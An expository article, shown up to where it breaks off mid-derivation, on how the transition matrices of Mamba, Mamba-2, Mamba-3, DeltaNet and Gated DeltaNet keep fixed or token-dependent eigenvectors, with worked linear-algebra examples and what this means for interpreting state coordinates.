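# Fixed and token-dependent eigenvectors in Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, and what they mean for interpretability

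## States, transition matrices and eigenvectors

Mamba, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 are neural network architectures for processing sequences, mostly text. They read text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, stores data for every earlier token and computes with all of it at each new one, so its memory grows with the text. The four architectures above instead keep a memory of fixed size, which they multiply by a matrix and add to at each token. Some large language models now use layers of this type, either alone or mixed with attention layers. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studied low-precision arithmetic for three such models: Nemotron-H, which uses a version of Mamba; Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet; and Kimi Linear, which uses a close relative of Gated DeltaNet.

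Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how the network computes with them. For a fixed-size memory, the difficulty depends partly on the eigenvectors of the transition matrices, which are the directions along which each matrix acts independently. These directions are the same at every token in Mamba but change with the token in DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7.

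### The recurrence

In the simplest case the memory is a vector $h_t$ of $n$ numbers, the *state*. At token $t$ the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t .$$

The $n \times n$ *transition matrix* $A_t$ transforms the existing state. The vector $b_t$, called the *write*, is the new content added to the state. To produce its output $y_t$, the layer multiplies the new state by another matrix, $C_t$, so $y_t = C_t h_t$. All vectors are columns, so matrices multiply them from the left. $A_t$, $b_t$ and $C_t$ may all depend on the current token through $x_t$, the vector that represents it at that layer. In many designs, they also depend on the few tokens just before it.

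Starting from an empty state and substituting the formula into itself gives

$$h_t = b_t + A_t b_{t-1} + A_t A_{t-1} b_{t-2} + \dots$$

By the time the layer reads the state, whatever an early token added to it has therefore been multiplied by every later transition matrix, in order. Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026), in *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, point out that this form separates what enters the state from what happens to it afterwards. The form is also linear in the state, however complicated the functions that produce $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the tokens. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM are not linear in the state, because their gates depend on the previous hidden state.

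### Keys, values and queries

DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 store a matrix rather than a single vector. From each $x_t$, the layer computes a *key* $k_t$, a *value* $v_t$ and a *query* $q_t$, terms borrowed from attention, the core operation of transformers. In the basic version, it computes them by multiplying $x_t$ by three learned matrices. The key determines where in the state to write, the value determines what to write, and the query determines where to read.

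Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, show how a matrix state comes out of attention. Ordinary attention weights each earlier value by an exponential function of the match between its key and the current query. Without the exponential and the normalization, the output is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t .$$

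The sum in the large brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can accumulate it token by token and discard the individual keys and values. Yang and colleagues keep this sum as their state. Its transpose fits the column convention better, and with a transition matrix added the recurrence becomes

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t .$$

The product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a *rank-one matrix*, so every column is a multiple of $k_t$. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) uses this layout with a simple transition that multiplies the whole state by a single number $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1.

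When $A_t = I$, the identity matrix, the layer keeps the old state and adds each new entry to it. If it stores the value $(2, 1)$ at the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0, 3)$ at the key $(0, 1)$, a query of $(1, 0)$ returns $(2, 1)$ exactly, because the query is perpendicular to the second key. If the second key is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the same query returns $(2, 1) + 0.6 \cdot (0, 3) = (2, 2.8)$, which is the right value plus 60 per cent of the wrong one. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) notes that lossless reading requires a query perpendicular to all the other stored keys. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular keys. A purely additive layer also writes without checking what the state already returns for that key, so conflicting entries accumulate. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason for forgetting and for corrective updates,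 both of which work through $A_t$.

The matrix state needs no new theory, because it is a set of vector states side by side. $S_t$ has one row for each coordinate of the key and one column for each coordinate of the value. Writing $s_t^{(j)}$ for column $j$ and $v_{t,j}$ for the $j$-th number in $v_t$,

$$s_t^{(j)} = A_t\, s_{t-1}^{(j)} + v_{t,j}\, k_t .$$

Column $j$ of the state follows the vector recurrence, with write $b_t = v_{t,j} k_t$ and readout $C_t = q_t^\top$. Every column evolves by the same $A_t$, and no column affects another. Tumma and colleagues rely on this independence when they rotate all the values of a layer. The rotation mixes the state's columns and rotates the outputs in the same way, so undoing it at the end recovers the original result for every recurrence in their survey. We can therefore study the directions in which the memory decays by looking at how $A_t$ acts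 on one column.

### Eigenvectors and diagonalization

An *eigenvector* of a matrix $A$ is a nonzero vector $u$ that $A$ only stretches or shrinks: $Au = \lambda u$. The number $\lambda$ is its *eigenvalue*. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(1, 1)$ by $A$ gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, so $(1, 1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. Multiplying $(1, -1)$ by $A$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, so $(1, -1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. Every vector in the plane is a combination of these two eigenvectors, so they form an *eigenbasis*.

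In the original coordinates, each number in the state affects the other. A state of $(3, 1)$ becomes $(2.3, 1.3)$ after one step, and the second number grows because a fifth of the first is added to it. In the eigenbasis, each coordinate changes independently of the other. The state $(3,1)$ equals $2 \cdot (1,1) + 1 \cdot (1,-1)$, so its coordinates there are 2 and 1. Each step multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.5, so they are 1.8 and 0.5 after one step and about 0.70 and 0.001 after ten.

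*Diagonalization* is the general form of this change of coordinates. Put the eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix $Q$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$ that is zero elsewhere. Then $A = Q \Lambda Q^{-1}$. With $\hat h_t = Q^{-1} h_t$ as the new state, the recurrence and its readout turn into

$$\hat h_t = \Lambda \hat h_{t-1} + Q^{-1} b_t, \qquad y_t = (C_t Q)\, \hat h_t .$$

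Each coordinate of $\hat h_t$, called a *mode*, now follows its own scalar recurrence. The outputs $y_t$ are identical to those of the original layer for every input. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) proves this for any fixed invertible $Q$, whether or not $Q$ diagonalizes the transition matrix, so the choice of coordinates for the state doesn't affect the layer's behaviour.

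Some matrices have no eigenbasis. For example, the eigenvectors of the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ are all multiples of $(1, 0)$, so they don't span the plane. A 90-degree rotation of the plane has no real eigenvectors, because it turns every nonzero real vector off its own line, but it does have eigenvectors with complex entries. A complex mode corresponds to a pair of real coordinates that rotate into each other and don't mix with any others.

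### When the matrix changes from token to token

If the layer uses the same matrix $A$ at every token, its eigenvectors are also the same at every token. The state space models before Mamba worked this way, which made them fast to train because the layer reduces to a convolution. But with a constant $A$, what happens to an old write depends only on its age. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) identified this as these models' main weakness on text. They pointed to a task where the tokens to memorize sit at random positions among irrelevant ones, and a layer with constant dynamics cannot keep the relevant tokens and drop the rest. They therefore let the layer's parameters depend on the token.

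A matrix can change a great deal and still keep its eigenvectors. Compare $A$ with

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every entry differs from the corresponding entry in $A$, and two have changed sign, but $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are still eigenvectors of $A'$, now with eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.8. A layer that switched between $A$ and $A'$ according to the token would have the same two modes at every step. The token would determine how fast each mode decays, but the modes would never mix. Mamba's transition matrices behave the same way and are simpler because they are already diagonal.

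The third possibility is that the eigenvectors themselves depend on the token. Set $A$ beside

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ have the same eigenvalues and both are diagonalizable, but the eigenvectors of $B$ lie along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, halfway between those of $A$. Changing to the eigenbasis of $A$ makes $A$ diagonal but turns $B$ into a matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, so the coordinates leak into each other again whenever $B$ is applied. In DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the eigenvectors of the transition matrices likewise differ from token to token.

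One can tell the two situations apart without computing eigenvectors. Two matrices *commute* if multiplying them in either order gives the same result, and their *commutator* $AB - BA$ measures the failure. For the matrices above,

$$AA' - A'A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB - BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The *transition family* of a layer is the set of all transition matrices it can produce, over all inputs and steps. A *fixed eigenbasis* is a single basis in which every member of that family is diagonal. Such a basis exists exactly when every member of the family is diagonalizable and every two members commute. This is a classical theorem of linear algebra, which Rochau applies to these layers. The criterion does not depend on the writes or the readout.

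Half of the proof is immediate. In a shared eigenbasis both matrices are diagonal, and diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry, so their order makes no difference. For the other half, suppose $AB = BA$ and $Au = \lambda u$. Then

$$A(Bu) = B(Au) = \lambda\,(Bu),$$

which means that $B$ sends $u$ to a vector that $A$ also scales by $\lambda$. If the multiples of $u$ are the only vectors that $A$ scales by $\lambda$, then $Bu$ must be one of them, and $u$ is an eigenvector of $B$ too. If $A$ scales a whole plane or larger subspace by $\lambda$, any direction in it will do for $A$, and since $B$ is diagonalizable one can pick directions there that suit $B$. The same reasoning extends to a whole family of matrices, even an infinite one.

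In Rochau's survey of published architectures, most have a fixed eigenbasis, including all three generations of Mamba. The third generation's eigenbasis is complex because the model rotates pairs of coordinates. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 have no fixed eigenbasis unless their weights are degenerate, for example when the key map sends every token to the same line.

### Privileged bases

An eigenbasis is easy to confuse with a *privileged basis*, a different concept from interpretability research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls a basis privileged if some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The paper's standard example is an activation function like ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate with zero,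 so its effect depends on the axes. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But if $(1,-1)$ is first rotated by 45 degrees counterclockwise, it lies along the positive first axis, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple test for the opposite case, using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input. If multiplying these vectors by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that come next by $M^{-1}$ gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates, nothing about the old coordinates was special, and asking what coordinate 17 means makes no sense. According to the 2021 account, this holds in a transformer for keys, queries and values, and for the residual stream, the running sum through which the layers pass information to each other.

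Training may favor particular coordinates even when the architecture gives no reason to. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined why certain residual-stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other, when theory predicts that large features should spread over all coordinates. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, so its computation did not depend on those axes. After ruling out other explanations, they tentatively attributed the large values to the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately.

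An eigenbasis, by contrast, is a property of the transition matrices. Any fixed change of coordinates changes the vectors that describe it, but not the eigenvalues or the independence of the modes. Either kind of basis can exist without the other. A ReLU layer without recurrence has a privileged basis but no transition matrix. If a layer shrinks its whole state by a single factor, every basis is an eigenbasis, so the transition singles out no direction, and Tumma and colleagues can rotate the layer's keys and queries together without changing the output. They cannot carry the state in a rotated basis when each coordinate has its own decay rate, because a general rotation does not commute with unequal decay, so the transition then ties the arithmetic to particular axes.

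Whether a researcher can give a coordinate of the state a lasting label depends partly on whether the eigenvectors stay the same from token to token. Suppose the coordinate along $(1,1)$ is large whenever the text is inside a quotation, and a researcher labels it the quotation signal. If the next token brings $A$ or $A'$, which both have $(1,1)$ as an eigenvector, the coordinate keeps nine tenths or one fifth of its content, and the label still fits what remains. If the next token brings $B$, one unit along $(1,1)$ becomes 0.7 along $(1,1)$ and 0.2 along $(1,-1)$, a coordinate that may already have another label. After a few dozen tokens with different eigenvectors, each coordinate holds a mix of old writes in proportions that depend on the tokens in between, so a label that was right at one token can be wrong at the next. Even a coordinate that doesn't mix with others can be hard to label,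 because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated features.

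## Mamba: the step size changes decay rates and leaves the eigenvectors alone

All the transition matrices in a Mamba layer come from a constant matrix $A$, which the layer learns in training and which no token can change afterwards. What the token supplies is a positive number, the *step size* $\Delta_t$, and the transition matrix is the matrix exponential $A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$. This exponential has the same eigenvectors as $A$ whatever the step size, so a token can make the modes decay faster or slower but cannot change their directions. (From here on, $A$ without a subscript means this constant matrix and not the numerical example used earlier.)

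### From a differential equation to a transition matrix

Mamba inherits the formula from older state space models, which describe a state that changes continuously in time. For an input that is a single number $u$, the state obeys

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau} = A\,h(\tau) + B\,u(\tau),$$

where the column vector $B$ determines how the input enters the state. Text has no continuous time, so the model treats token $t$ as an input that stays constant for a duration $\Delta_t$. Within that interval the equation has constant coefficients and an exact solution. Measure $\tau$ from the start of the interval, move $Ah$ to the left-hand side and multiply by $e^{-\tau A}$. By the product rule, the left-hand side becomes a single derivative:

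$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\Big(e^{-\tau A} h(\tau)\Big) = e^{-\tau A} B_t u_t .$$

Integrating from $0$ to $\Delta_t$ and multiplying by $e^{\Delta_t A}$ gives

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Big(\int_0^{\Delta_t} e^{rA}\,dr\Big) B_t u_t .$$

This is the familiar recurrence, with $A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$ as the transition matrix and the second term as the write.

The exponential of a matrix is the power series $e^M = I + M + \tfrac12 M^2 + \tfrac16 M^3 + \dots$ Suppose $A = Q\Lambda Q^{-1}$ with $\Lambda$ diagonal. Then $A^2 = Q\Lambda Q^{-1}Q\Lambda Q^{-1} = Q\Lambda^2Q^{-1}$, the higher powers work the same way, and $Q$ comes out of the whole series:

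$$A_t = Q\big(I + \Delta_t\Lambda + \tfrac12\Delta_t^2\Lambda^2 + \dots\big)Q^{-1} = Q\,e^{\Delta_t\Lambda}\,Q^{-1}.$$

The step size appears only in the diagonal matrix in the middle. An eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is therefore an eigenvector of every $A_t$, with eigenvalue $e^{\Delta_t\lambda}$. If $\lambda$ is negative, $e^{\Delta_t\lambda}$ lies between 0 and 1 and the mode decays.

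If $A = \mathrm{diag}(-1, -4)$, a token with $\Delta_t = 0.1$ multiplies the first coordinate by $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ and the second by $e^{-0.4} = 0.670$. A token with $\Delta_t = 0.5$ multiplies them by $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ and $e^{-2} = 0.135$. The step size scales both exponents equally, so the second factor is always the fourth power of the first.

The same thing happens when $A$ is not diagonal, though it is harder to see. The matrix with rows $(-2.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -2.5)$ also has eigenvalues $-1$ and $-4$, but its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Its transition matrices for the two step sizes are

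$$e^{0.1A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.788 & 0.117 \\ 0.117 & 0.788 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{0.5A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.371 & 0.236 \\ 0.236 & 0.371 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Increasing the step size roughly halves the diagonal entries of the transition matrix and doubles the off-diagonal ones, but the eigenvectors stay the same. The matrix multiplies $(1,1)$ by 0.905 at the smaller step size and by 0.607 at the larger one. It multiplies $(1,-1)$ by 0.670 and 0.135, respectively.

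Gu and Dao's paper gives the exact integral for the write, but Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that the released code for the first two generations of Mamba replaces it with $\Delta_t B_t u_t$. For the mode with $\lambda = -4$ and a step of 0.5, the exact coefficient is 0.216 and the code's is 0.5. The code still uses the exact exponential for the transition, so the shortcut doesn't affect the eigenvectors.

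### What the token controls

A Mamba layer applies this recurrence many times in parallel. Each coordinate of its input vector is a *channel* with a separate state of $N$ numbers, so a layer with $D$ channels stores $DN$ numbers in total. In Gu and Dao's language models $N$ is 16. The matrix $A$ is diagonal and differs from channel to channel, which makes $D \times 16$ learned decay rates that stay the same for all text. The vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the token, and all channels in the layer use the same two. The step size depends on both the token and the channel:

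$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}\big(p + s(x_t)\big), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z) = \log(1 + e^z),$$

where $p$ is a learned offset for the channel and $s$ is a learned linear function of the token's vector. The softplus keeps the result positive.

Before training, the 16 diagonal entries of $A$ are $-1, -2, \dots, -16$, and the offsets alone would give step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. At the smallest step size, the slowest mode keeps 99.9 per cent of its content per token and takes almost 700 tokens to lose half of it. At the largest step size, the fastest mode loses 80 per cent of its content in one token.

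Gu and Dao make $\Delta$ depend on the token but not $A$, because $A$ affects the layer only through the product $\Delta A$, so a token-dependent $\Delta$ already makes the transition token-dependent. They expected a token-dependent $A$ to perform about as well and left it out for simplicity. The two options are not equivalent, however, because each channel has one $\Delta_t$ but sixteen entries in $A$. In the example above, no step size gives the factors 0.6 and 0.9. Mamba also cannot clear a channel's slow modes and keep its fast ones. A token that cuts the slow mode to 0.135 needs $\Delta_t = 2$, which cuts the fast mode to $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003.

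Lahoti and colleagues later tried a token-dependent $A$ in Mamba-3 and found similar performance with and without it. This supports the expectation only in part, because the decay part of $A$ in Mamba-3 is a single number for a large block of the state. Making it depend on the token lets the layer control how much it forgets separately from how strongly it writes, but all modes in the block still decay at the same rate. *TIDES* (2026) makes each mode's decay rate depend on the input, so a layer could multiply two modes by 0.6 and 0.9 at one token and by 0.9 and 0.6 at the next. The modes would still not mix. A fixed eigenbasis therefore does not guarantee a constant ratio of log-decays, although Mamba has both.

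Gu and Dao also measured how much each token-dependent part lowers perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In models of about 350 million parameters, perplexity was 10.93 with $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ all constant. It fell to 10.15 when only $B$ depended on the token, 9.98 when only $C$ did, and 9.81 when only $\Delta$ did. With all three token-dependent, it was 8.71. The step size $\Delta$ helps most by itself, but about half of the total gain came from also making $B$ and $C$ token-dependent, which lets the token change where the layer writes and reads.

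### A separate clock for each channel

One can read $\Delta_t$ as the time that passes during token $t$. Let $T_t = \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t$ be the total time up to that token. Exponentials of multiples of the same matrix combine by adding the multiples, so everything that happens to a write between token $s$ and token $t$ reduces to

$$A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} = e^{(T_t - T_s)A}.$$

Three tokens with steps 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, in any order, have the same effect on old content as a single token with step 0.7. In both cases, the slow mode keeps 0.497 of its old content and the fast mode keeps 0.061. Within a channel, the intervening tokens affect an old write only by determining how much time has passed since it was made. The transition part of the channel is therefore a constant system in which each token sets how much time passes.

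Several papers adopt this picture. *SeRpEnt* (2025) and *MambaByte* (2024) treat the tokens as samples of a continuous signal, taken at times equal to the running sum of the step sizes. *SurgicalMamba* (2026), a model that recognizes the phase of a surgery from video, starts with the clock and derives the change in step size from it. It defines a constant system in "event time", which runs faster than ordinary time when the procedure is changing. If event time runs at speed $\alpha$, the chain rule multiplies the whole right-hand side of the differential equation by $\alpha$. Solving the equation over one video frame then gives the usual update with $\alpha\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$, so changing the speed of the clock is equivalent to changing the step size. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) applies the idea to language and interprets $\Delta_t$ as the processing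 time of a word.

The time in question is internal to the model. *TIDES* objects that Mamba's $\Delta_t$ is a learned gate and not a physical interval: if measurements arrive at irregular times, Mamba can learn of the gaps only as an additional input. Gu and Dao make the connection to gates exact in a small case. Take $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, and let $z$ be the number inside the softplus. Then

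$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} = 1 - g_t, \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t u_t,$$

where $g_t = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the standard sigmoid gate of older recurrent networks. When $g_t$ is near 0, almost no time passes and the layer skips the token, which is useful for a filler word such as "um". When $g_t$ is near 1, the old content decays away and the current input replaces it, which is useful at the boundary between two unrelated documents.

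Treating the step size as a clock describes the transitions better than the writes. Under the exact formula, the write in a mode with rate $\lambda$ levels off as the step grows, because the integral that scales it approaches $1/|\lambda|$. Under the approximation in the released code, the write grows in proportion to $\Delta_t$. Because $B_t$ and $C_t$ change with every token, only the decay of old content follows a constant system.

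Each channel has its own step size, so the same token can produce a large step in one channel and a small step in another. The function $s$ determines how independently the step sizes vary. In Gu and Dao's first version, $s$ computes a single number from the token and uses it for all channels, on the grounds that every channel should ignore an irrelevant token. The channels' step sizes then differ only because of their offsets. Their more general version reduces the token's vector to $R$ numbers and computes each channel's adjustment from those. Perplexity was 9.12 with constant step sizes, 8.97 with $R = 1$ and 8.71 with $R = 64$, so most of the improvement came from letting step sizes respond to different properties of the token. The eigenvectors stay fixed even when step sizes differ between channels, because the whole layer's transition matrix, with its $DN$ diagonal entries, is diagonal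 in the same coordinates at every token.

### When one basis works for every matrix

Mamba's formula shows that its eigenbasis is fixed. Other layers need the test introduced earlier: a transition family has a fixed eigenbasis exactly when every member is diagonalizable and every two members commute. Terzić, Hersche and colleagues noted before Rochau, in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024), that a layer with token-dependent matrices needs one basis for all of them, a stricter requirement than a separate basis for each.

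The earlier argument only sketched why the two conditions are enough when a matrix scales a whole plane by the same factor, or when the family is large. A full proof goes by induction on the size $n$ of the matrices. If $n = 1$, or if every member is a multiple of the identity, any basis works. Otherwise some member $M$ has at least two different eigenvalues. The vectors that $M$ scales by a given eigenvalue form a subspace, called an eigenspace. Each eigenspace has fewer than $n$ dimensions because there are at least two of them, and together they span the whole space because $M$ is diagonalizable. Every other member $M'$ commutes with $M$, so it sends each eigenspace $E$ of $M$ into itself, by the earlier calculation. The whole family therefore restricts to $E$, where its members still commute. If they are also still diagonalizable there, the induction hypothesis gives $E$ a basis of vectors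 that are eigenvectors of every member. Joining these bases gives the fixed eigenbasis.

The last step is to show that $M'$ is diagonalizable on $E$. Any vector $w$ in $E$ is a sum $w_1 + \dots + w_m$ of eigenvectors of $M'$ with different eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$. Applying $M' - \mu_2 I$ removes $w_2$ and multiplies $w_1$ by the nonzero number $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. Doing the same with $\mu_3, \dots, \mu_m$ leaves only a nonzero multiple of $w_1$. These operations keep vectors in $E$, so $w_1$ lies in $E$, and so do the other $w_j$ by the same argument. The eigenvectors of $M'$ in $E$ therefore span $E$.

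This argument doesn't depend on the number of matrices, so it covers the infinitely many transitions a layer can produce. Rochau instead handles infinite families by choosing at most $n^2$ members that span the rest. A basis that diagonalizes those members also diagonalizes every linear combination of them.

The two conditions do not involve writes or reads, so Mamba can write in a different direction at every token and still keep its fixed eigenbasis.

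A layer can fail the test in two ways. The first is that a transition matrix may have no eigenbasis. H3, a predecessor of Mamba, has a layer like this, whose constant transition shifts each number in the state to the next slot and discards the last. With two slots, the matrix has rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and all its eigenvectors are multiples of $(0,1)$. The matrix commutes with itself, so commuting is not enough to pass the test. But changing the upper right entry from 0 to a tiny positive $\varepsilon$ removes the failure, because the matrix then has two different eigenvalues, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $-\sqrt\varepsilon$, and therefore an eigenbasis. Terzić and colleagues rely on the general fact that an arbitrarily small change can make any constant matrix diagonalizable over the complex numbers.

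The other failure occurs when two transition matrices do not commute, and no small change to them fixes it. The entries of the commutator vary continuously with those of the two matrices, so an entry of 0.08 stays nonzero under every sufficiently small change. Using complex numbers doesn't help either, because whether two matrices commute doesn't depend on the coordinates.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

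The same two authors simplified the transition further in Mamba-2. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, replaced the diagonal matrix with a multiple of the identity:

$$A_t = \alpha_t I, \qquad \alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t a},$$

where $a$ is a negative number. They also grouped the channels into *heads*, typically of 64 or 128 channels, which all use the same $\alpha_t$. With 64 channels and 128 state numbers per channel, a single factor governs the decay of 8,192 numbers. Dao and Gu describe this as a slight loss of expressive power in return for much faster training, because the layer can now run on the matrix multiplication units of modern chips. Their algorithm was 2 to 8 times as fast as the optimized one for Mamba.

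Mamba-2's transition is a multiple of the identity, which commutes with every matrix, so Mamba-2 passes the test trivially. Every nonzero vector is an eigenvector, and every basis is an eigenbasis. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) observes that the transition changes the magnitude of the state but never its direction, so only new writes can turn it. For example, with $\alpha_t = 0.6$, a state of $(3,1)$ becomes $(1.8, 0.6)$. Mamba-2 therefore has a fixed eigenbasis only in the weakest sense, because its transition picks out no particular axes, whereas the different decay rates in the first Mamba pick out 16 in each channel. Those 16 axes may or may not be interpretable.

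Mamba-3 adds rotations. It divides the state of each head into fixed pairs of coordinates. At token $t$, it multiplies pair $i$ by

$$\rho_t \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi_{t,i} & -\sin\varphi_{t,i} \\ \sin\varphi_{t,i} & \cos\varphi_{t,i} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho_t = e^{\Delta_t a_t}, \quad \varphi_{t,i} = \Delta_t\theta_{t,i} .$$

All pairs in a head decay by the same $\rho_t$, but each has its own angle, and both $a_t$ and $\theta_{t,i}$ depend on the token. Lahoti and colleagues added the rotations because real, positive decay factors are not enough for some very simple tasks, such as parity, which is deciding whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is even or odd. A pair that turns by 180 degrees at each 1 and does not turn at each 0 solves parity, whereas a positive factor can shrink a number but never flip its sign. In Liang and Song's experiments, Mamba-3's scaled accuracy on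 parity was 100 per cent. It was 3 per cent without rotation and 4 per cent with rotation angles that did not depend on the token.

Two rotations of the same plane commute, since turning by 30 degrees and then by 90 gives the same result as the reverse. Rotations of different pairs act on different coordinates, so they commute as well, and the common factor $\rho_t$ changes nothing. For the eigenbasis, one has to use complex numbers. Writing $R(\varphi)$ for the rotation matrix,

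$$\rho\,R(\varphi)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -i \end{pmatrix} = \rho\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi + i\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi - i\cos\varphi \end{pmatrix} = \rho\,e^{i\varphi}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -i \end{pmatrix},$$

and likewise $(1, i)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\rho e^{-i\varphi}$. Neither vector depends on the angle or the decay. The token changes the eigenvalues, now complex, and the eigenvectors stay where they are. Liang and Song show that each such step is also the exact solution of a differential equation, whose matrix on one pair is $a_t I + \theta_{t,i} J$, where $J$ is the rotation by 90 degrees. All matrices of this form commute, so the derivation for the first Mamba carries over even though the constant $A$ is gone. So is the simple clock, because the token can now change the rotation and the decay independently.

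That independence is new in Mamba-3. Gu and Dao tried complex entries in the constant $A$ of the first Mamba, but they did worse on text than real entries, with a perplexity of 9.16 compared with 8.71 for real ones. In that complex version, a single step size controls both decay and rotation, so each eigenvalue can only move along a fixed spiral, as Rochau notes. A token that rotates the state by a larger angle must therefore also erase more of it. In Mamba-3, a token can rotate a pair by 180 degrees while keeping nearly all of the pair's content.

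Mamba-3 also changes the write to combine the current token with the previous one, and its implementation folds the rotations into the reads and writes. Neither affects the transition matrices above. The fixed eigenbasis depends on the pairs being fixed. If the plane of rotation could depend on the token, the matrices would generally no longer commute, so they would not share an eigenbasis. For example, turning a book a quarter-turn about a vertical axis and then about a horizontal one leaves it in a different position from the same two turns in reverse order.

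## DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet: each token brings its own eigenvectors

In DeltaNet, the token determines a direction in the state as well as a rate of decay. The layer computes a key $k_t$ of length 1 and a number $\beta_t$, the *write strength*, and its transition matrix is

$$A_t = I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top .$$

This matrix shrinks the part of the state along the key and leaves the part perpendicular to it unchanged. Different tokens have different keys, so the eigenvectors change from token to token. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the same matrix by a single number, which changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

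### The delta rule

The formula comes from treating the state as a lookup table that the layer corrects at every token. The *delta rule* compares the value $S^\top k_t$ that the state returns for the key with the value $v_t$ that the layer wants to store, and writes only a correction. The squared error at token $t$ is

$$L_t(S) = \tfrac12 \,\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t \rVert^2 .$$

Let $e = S^\top k_t - v_t$ be the error vector. Its $j$-th entry is $\sum_i S_{ij} k_{t,i} - v_{t,j}$, so the derivative of $L_t$ with respect to $S_{ij}$ is $k_{t,i}\, e_j$, and the whole gradient is the rank-one matrix $k_t e^\top$. One step of gradient descent from the old state, with step size $\beta_t$, gives

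$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \beta_t k_t \big(S_{t-1}^\top k_t - v_t\big)^\top = \big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top .$$

The layer takes this step for every token it reads, even after training, when the weights that produce keys, values and write strengths are fixed and only the state changes. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) traces the layer to 2021 work by Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber. The layer became practical for language models when Yang and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel.

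Because the key has length 1, the error at that key after the update is $1 - \beta_t$ times the error before it. With $\beta_t = 0$ the layer ignores the token, and with $\beta_t = 1$ it replaces the stored value completely. In the standard version $\beta_t$ is the sigmoid of a linear function of the token's vector, so it lies strictly between 0 and 1. (Some versions double it, which helps with state tracking.)

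In the earlier example, a layer stores $(2,1)$ at the key $(1,0)$ and then $(0,3)$ at the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\beta = 1$, looking up the second key before the second write returns $0.6 \cdot (2,1) = (1.2, 0.6)$, so the layer adds the correction $(0,3) - (1.2, 0.6) = (-1.2, 2.4)$ at that key. A query with the second key then returns $(0,3)$, whereas an additive layer would return $(1.2, 3.6)$. But the correction also changes the result of a query with the first key from $(2,1)$ to $(2,1) + 0.6 \cdot (-1.2, 2.4) = (1.28, 2.44)$. In general, a write changes the value stored at another key in proportion to the inner product of the two keys.

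### The eigenvectors of one transition

Multiplying the key by its own transition matrix gives

$$A_t k_t = k_t - \beta_t k_t (k_t^\top k_t) = (1 - \beta_t)\, k_t ,$$

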